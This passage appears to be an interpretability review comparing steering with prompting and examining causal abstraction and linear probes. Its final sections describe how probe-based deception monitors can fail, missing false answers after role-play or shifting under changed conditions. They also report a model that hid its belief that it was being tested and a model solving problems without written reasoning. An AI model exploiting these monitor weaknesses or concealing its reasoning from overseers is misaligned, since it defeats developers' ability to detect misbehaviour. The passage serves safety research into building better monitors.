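A developer who wants cheerful answers can simply ask for them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared this with steering for goals at three levels of detail. For sentiment, a broad goal might be enthusiasm, a narrower one celebratory emphasis, and the most specific one the word "hooray". The scores below, for Gemma 2 9B, combine how well the answers express the goal, follow the instruction and read as fluent text, on a scale of 0 to 4:

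| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Difference in means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |

Steering nearly matched the prompt on broad goals, but the difference in means almost never produced the right words. A vector trained for the purpose did much better, so the failure was at least partly due to how the vector was chosen. A fixed vector may still be poorly suited to producing specific words, since it pushes the model towards "hooray" at every position when the word belongs in only one or two.

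Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured a wider range of side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and social bias. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts. Their main baseline was a short prompt for each concept, written by another language model. No method that edits hidden states made the model express the concepts more strongly than this baseline did without causing worse side effects overall. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often persisted, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

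This seems to conflict with *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which reports that its steering method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, a popular benchmark. But AxBench checks for only two side effects, poor fluency and failure to follow instructions. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of the method on the larger Gemma model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2 but caused an average normalised loss of 0.12 on other measures.

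Steering and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, perform more similarly on some tasks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to make models judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. On a measure that penalises bias, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. Steering was slightly ahead in other widely used languages, 85.4 to 84.6, but behind in less common ones, 65.3 to 70.1. The best steering strengths largely preserved fluency, but higher ones damaged it. Factual knowledge deteriorated sharply as steering suppressed the content of the arguments.

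These studies used small open models, several of them from 2024, so the gap between steering and prompting could differ in the largest current models. Steering still has the practical advantage that one can adjust its strength continuously.

### Why the same vector works on some inputs and not others

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Some variation would occur even if the concept were perfectly linear. Suppose a vector always adds 2 to the log-odds of a positive continuation. For a neutral prompt that starts at log-odds of 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but for a gloomy one that starts at −5, it rises only from 0.007 to 0.047. Similarly, in the GPT-2 results, the same edit produced 91% positive continuations for neutral prompts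 and 41% for negative ones.

This can't explain effects in the wrong direction. For those, the vector must have a different meaning in different contexts, or the later layers must respond to it differently.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, moving in a straight line can take the hidden state away from the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared two paths between states h₀ and h₁:

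straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are positions on a fitted curve, and s now maps a position to a hidden state. On the circle of weekdays, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight path is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where no day stands out. The midpoint of the curved path is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

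This fits the earlier result that only the curved path takes Llama 3.1 8B through the days in order. To measure how unnatural the model's outputs were along the way, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and calculated the average distance from it:

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
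| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would produce natural outputs at each step. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line, though they matched the curve much less closely for ages than for weekdays.

Both paths end at the same hidden state, so these results concern the intermediate steps and don't show that straight-line steering misses its target. They also cover only concepts that have a known order and that the model names in its next token. Wurgaft and colleagues leave traits such as sycophancy to future work.

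Curveball steering attempts something similar for less tidy concepts. It maps a hidden state to features that include products of its entries, adds a vector there and maps the result back approximately. The same step in feature space can therefore become a different step in each part of the original space. These are the increases in style scores, out of 100, for two small models:

| Style | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
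|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rude | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excited | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sad | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Linear steering won four of these eight comparisons, lost three and tied one. Curveball won seven out of eight on multiple-choice questions about attitudes such as wealth-seeking. On Phi, however, linear steering shifted those answers by less than 3 percentage points for every attitude, although it had large effects on style. The strength or setup of linear steering may have been unsuitable for the multiple-choice test.

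### Is curvature to blame?

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that linear steering is brittle and has side effects because it assumes the geometry is flat when it is actually curved. They make a good case that this matters for weekdays and months, but the evidence is much weaker for steering in general.

Raval and colleagues' direct evidence of curvature is the ratio of the distance along a learned surface to the straight-line distance between the same points in a compressed space. They treat ratios other than 1 as a sign that the space isn't flat. But the two distances may be in different units. If decoding merely stretched a flat space by a factor of five, every ratio would be 5. Their other analyses suggest that different groups of hidden states need different directions and step sizes, so a separate vector for each group might work as well as a curve.

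The step size may also need to change from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a steering prompt strongly affects the hidden states at some tokens and barely affects them at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. Their method still moves hidden states in a straight line, using a fixed direction and adjusting only the strength at each token. It outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks.

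*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) also lets the context change the direction, by training small additions to the attention matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 1.55 on AxBench, against 1.32 for prompting, and 87.2 on a test of switching languages, against 84.5 for the best reference method. On personality traits, the two were almost equal. The method is close to fine-tuning and learns from a large collection of concepts, so its advantage may not come from context alone.

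Side effects can also occur in a perfectly flat space. With superposition, the directions of different concepts overlap, so changing one can disturb others, as Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. The steering vector may also be a poor choice, for instance if someone used probe weights for it.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including one that rotates hidden states along a sphere and others that follow learned curved paths. None of these non-linear methods beat the prompt on the balance between effect and side effects either, which suggests that flat geometry is not the main cause of the side effects.

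## Does a linearly readable concept tell us how the model will behave?

Suppose a model asserts a claim that a probe on its hidden states classifies as false. Even if the probe did well in tests, we can conclude that the model is lying only if the probe's direction has the same meaning in this conversation as in the texts used to fit it, and the later layers use the concept in the way we expect.

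### A truth probe in a long conversation

The first condition can fail within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a linear probe at the answer token to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions, so the probe could not succeed using only the word itself.

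They summarised the results for a set of questions with a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that, overall, the false answers look more factual to the probe than the true ones. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out.

The first test was a short script in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the assistant answers two questions wrongly, for instance by placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin for new science questions became negative, and a probe for ethical answers also flipped. These probes might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a second factuality probe on examples both with and without the opposite-day script. This required a direction that tracked factuality even when the script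 reversed the model's answers.

They then replayed two longer conversations. In one, from an earlier publication, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly and the sign of the second probe's margin:

| Questions | Preceding text | Correct answers | Margin |
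|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Positive, as trained |
| General facts | Either long conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | Chakras conversation | 0% | Negative |

So the probe still worked for general facts but reversed on the subject of the conversation. The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because the other relies on the assumption that the model has no conscious experience, which some people would dispute.

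A conversation that Gemma itself took part in gave a similar result to replaying somebody else's words. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Fiction had much less effect. The margin for questions about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed after Gemma's side of the conversation included a story about one. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance to begin with, so the longer tests would have been uninformative.

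Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-playing, not as a change in what the model knows. Another result supports this interpretation. When they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them, the margin moved partway back towards the facts.

The direction's meaning may have changed, or it may always have meant something like "true according to the character now speaking" and the researchers labelled it wrongly. The Othello model had a similar ambiguity between "mine" and "black". Training a probe on one opposite-day script rules out directions that flip with that script, but not directions that flip with other kinds of role-play. A probe trained on many role-playing conversations might find a direction that tracks the facts throughout. If none exists, that would be better evidence that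 the model has no general truth direction.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because people usually give each dictionary vector one label and apply it everywhere. A label based on short texts could be wrong late in a conversation, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test autoencoders. They did test Contrast-Consistent Search, an unsupervised method for finding a direction that classifies the "yes" and "no" versions of a question consistently. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy. After the long conversations, many of these did worse than chance even on general facts.

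The main probes read hidden states after the answer, so the experiments don't show that the model uses the probed directions to choose its answer. A separate test steered the hidden state just before the answer along a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. This worked as usual after the consciousness conversation but made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore have a different effect in another.

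### A variable and the computation around it

Even a direction with a perfectly stable meaning may say little about the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It makes two comparisons, whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are, and answers "yes" if both comparisons have the same result. For the first pair, the first layer computes two numbers:

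| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum, a, is 0 if the inputs are equal and 1 if they differ, so a linear probe on this layer can read the comparison perfectly. No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ could do this, because the equal pairs are at opposite corners of a square. The probe on this layer only recovers the result of the comparison, which the ReLU computes.

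We also can't tell from the probe how the network uses the result. Let b be the corresponding sum for the other two inputs. If a is 1, the answer is "yes" when b is 1 and "no" when b is 0. When the inputs are random, someone who knows only a can predict the answer no better than chance. Predicting it also requires b and the nonlinear rule that combines the two.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

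In causal abstraction, researchers test a more complete explanation by writing it as an algorithm and checking whether the network behaves like the algorithm under interventions. For the small network, the algorithm has two intermediate variables, the results of the comparisons. If swapping in the first result from another input changes the algorithm's answer, the corresponding swap in the network should change its answer in the same way.

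To make the swap, one needs to know where the network stores the variable. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state so that the variable occupies certain entries. Researchers apply φ to the states of both inputs, copy those entries from one to the other, and map the result back. If φ is a rotation, this amounts to

h′ = h + P(h_other − h),

where P projects onto a fixed subspace. Swaps of this kind appeared earlier as tests of whether a model uses a feature, as opposed to merely containing it. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

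Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that at every layer some hidden state leads to each possible output. (The softmax bottleneck can break the second condition, as it did for "lamp", but they expect this to be rare in practice.)

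φ can act as a lookup table. It can rewrite each hidden state as the variable's value and a code that identifies the input. A swap then combines the code for one input with a value from another. No real input produces this combination, so φ can map it back to any hidden state that gives the desired answer. It can do this separately for every combination, so we can't learn anything about how the network works from a perfect score.

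The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, the model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a complex non-linear φ, swaps in Pythia models matched the algorithm almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's accuracy.

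This gives linear maps a use that doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis. A rotation has to use the same subspace for every pair of inputs, so it can't store a separate answer for each, and the test can fail. A match that holds on new inputs is therefore much better evidence than a match through an unrestricted map. A failure is harder to interpret. Every linear swap fails on the onion code in small recurrent networks, although the networks clearly store and use the symbols.

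Restricting φ in this way can make it less accurate. For a small network trained on the two-comparison task, rotations worked well in early layers but much worse in the third, while a non-linear map worked in all of them. Either the third layer stores the comparisons non-linearly, or the non-linear map does some of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe the features are linear, but otherwise see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also warn that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

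One reply is that a genuine match should generalise. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. In tests by Sutter and colleagues, the non-linear map scored near-perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when training and testing used different names. Geiger and colleagues discuss an older version of this problem, the "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which hold that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful context for studying which mappings should count.

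This seems a better criterion than linearity alone. It would rule out a lookup table but could allow a simple non-linear rule, such as the one for editing an onion code. It isn't exact, though, since someone still has to decide how different the new inputs should be.

### A linear map can mislead too

Even a successful linear swap doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. Yet a linear swap can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

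For example, let the first entry of a hidden state be the useless gender neuron, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Let the second entry control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man next to the counter" has the state (−3, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" has (3, −1). Both lead to "is". Now swap the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the second state into the first. The states differ by (6, 0), whose projection onto the diagonal is (3, 3), so the result is

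(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2),

and the model writes "are". The diagonal picks up the difference in gender and turns part of it into a change in the entry that controls the verb. *Parasite Features* uses its title phrase for such combinations of a direction that distinguishes inputs and an unrelated one that steers outputs. Distributed alignment search found them in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

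The supposed feature is easy to rule out in the example, because the unedited model writes "is" for both sentences. This would be harder if the feature agreed with all of the model's ordinary answers. We could then erase the direction that distinguishes the inputs and check whether those answers change. In the example, setting the first entry to zero changes no verb. In a real model, unchanged answers would be less conclusive, since the model might store the same information elsewhere.

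The problem should be worst for methods that search for any subspace that produces the desired output, because the search selects for spurious combinations. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, and their vectors then changed the model's moves in the predicted way, so a spurious combination is less likely there, though not impossible.

### Probes as monitors

Developers nevertheless use probes to watch for misbehaviour, partly because they take little compute. The model has already computed the hidden state, so a linear probe needs only one more dot product. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal traffic that begins with "activation probes", a term that covers any classifier that reads hidden states, linear or not. The later stages are a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated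 investigation, followed by a human response.

The results from Gemma suggest two ways a lie detector based on a truth probe could fail. Suppose the detector flags any answer that the probe classifies as false. After the chakra conversation, the model gave false answers about chakras, but the probe tended to classify them as true, so the detector would usually miss them. On opposite day, it would flag most answers, even though the user had asked for false ones.

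Less dramatic changes also matter, because a monitor needs a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe's scores for honest messages average 0 and those for deceptive ones average 4, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2.33, invented changes in conditions would have these effects:

| Change in conditions | Deceptive messages caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
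| None | 95% | 1% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 75% | 0.04% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 99.6% | 9% | 0.998 |
| The two groups swap scores | 1% | 95% | 0.002 |

AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks messages, so it can't detect a shift that affects all of them equally. Gemma also showed some of this shift in the consciousness conversation, where true and false answers both moved towards "non-factual" as well as swapping order.

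False alarms matter even under the original conditions. If 100 out of a million messages are deceptive, the probe catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. It could still be a useful first filter, since a slower and more accurate reviewer would have to read only about 10,000 messages. But that reviewer would not see the five deceptive messages the probe missed.

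Truth probes that did well on one kind of statement sometimes did little better than chance on another. A probe for deception or misuse could generalise better or worse, so it needs its own tests, including on long conversations and role-play. Developers also have to repeat these tests for each new model. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe being studied stays the same.

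### Translating hidden states into text

Developers have more reason to look inside models because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read hidden states directly. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For these and other reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to explain a model's mechanisms in full, now gives more weight to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months.

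Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems that bear directly on making AI go well, and measuring its progress with experiments.

These changes don't depend on representations being linear. The Jacobian lens is linear apart from the final normalisation, but one of the main tools for turning hidden states into text is nonlinear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this tool, which uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Reinforcement learning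 trains the two together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The method did not require anyone to think of this belief in advance, as a probe would have. Its written descriptions can also express relations between concepts, which a lens's list of tokens cannot.

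A language model that describes hidden states is an extremely flexible non-linear map, so it might infer a plausible description from a few clues in the hidden state, even if the model under study never made the same inference. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. A linear probe can serve as one such check. The probe may have learned the wrong concept, but it is only a weighted sum, so it has far less capacity than a language model to add information that the hidden state doesn't contain.
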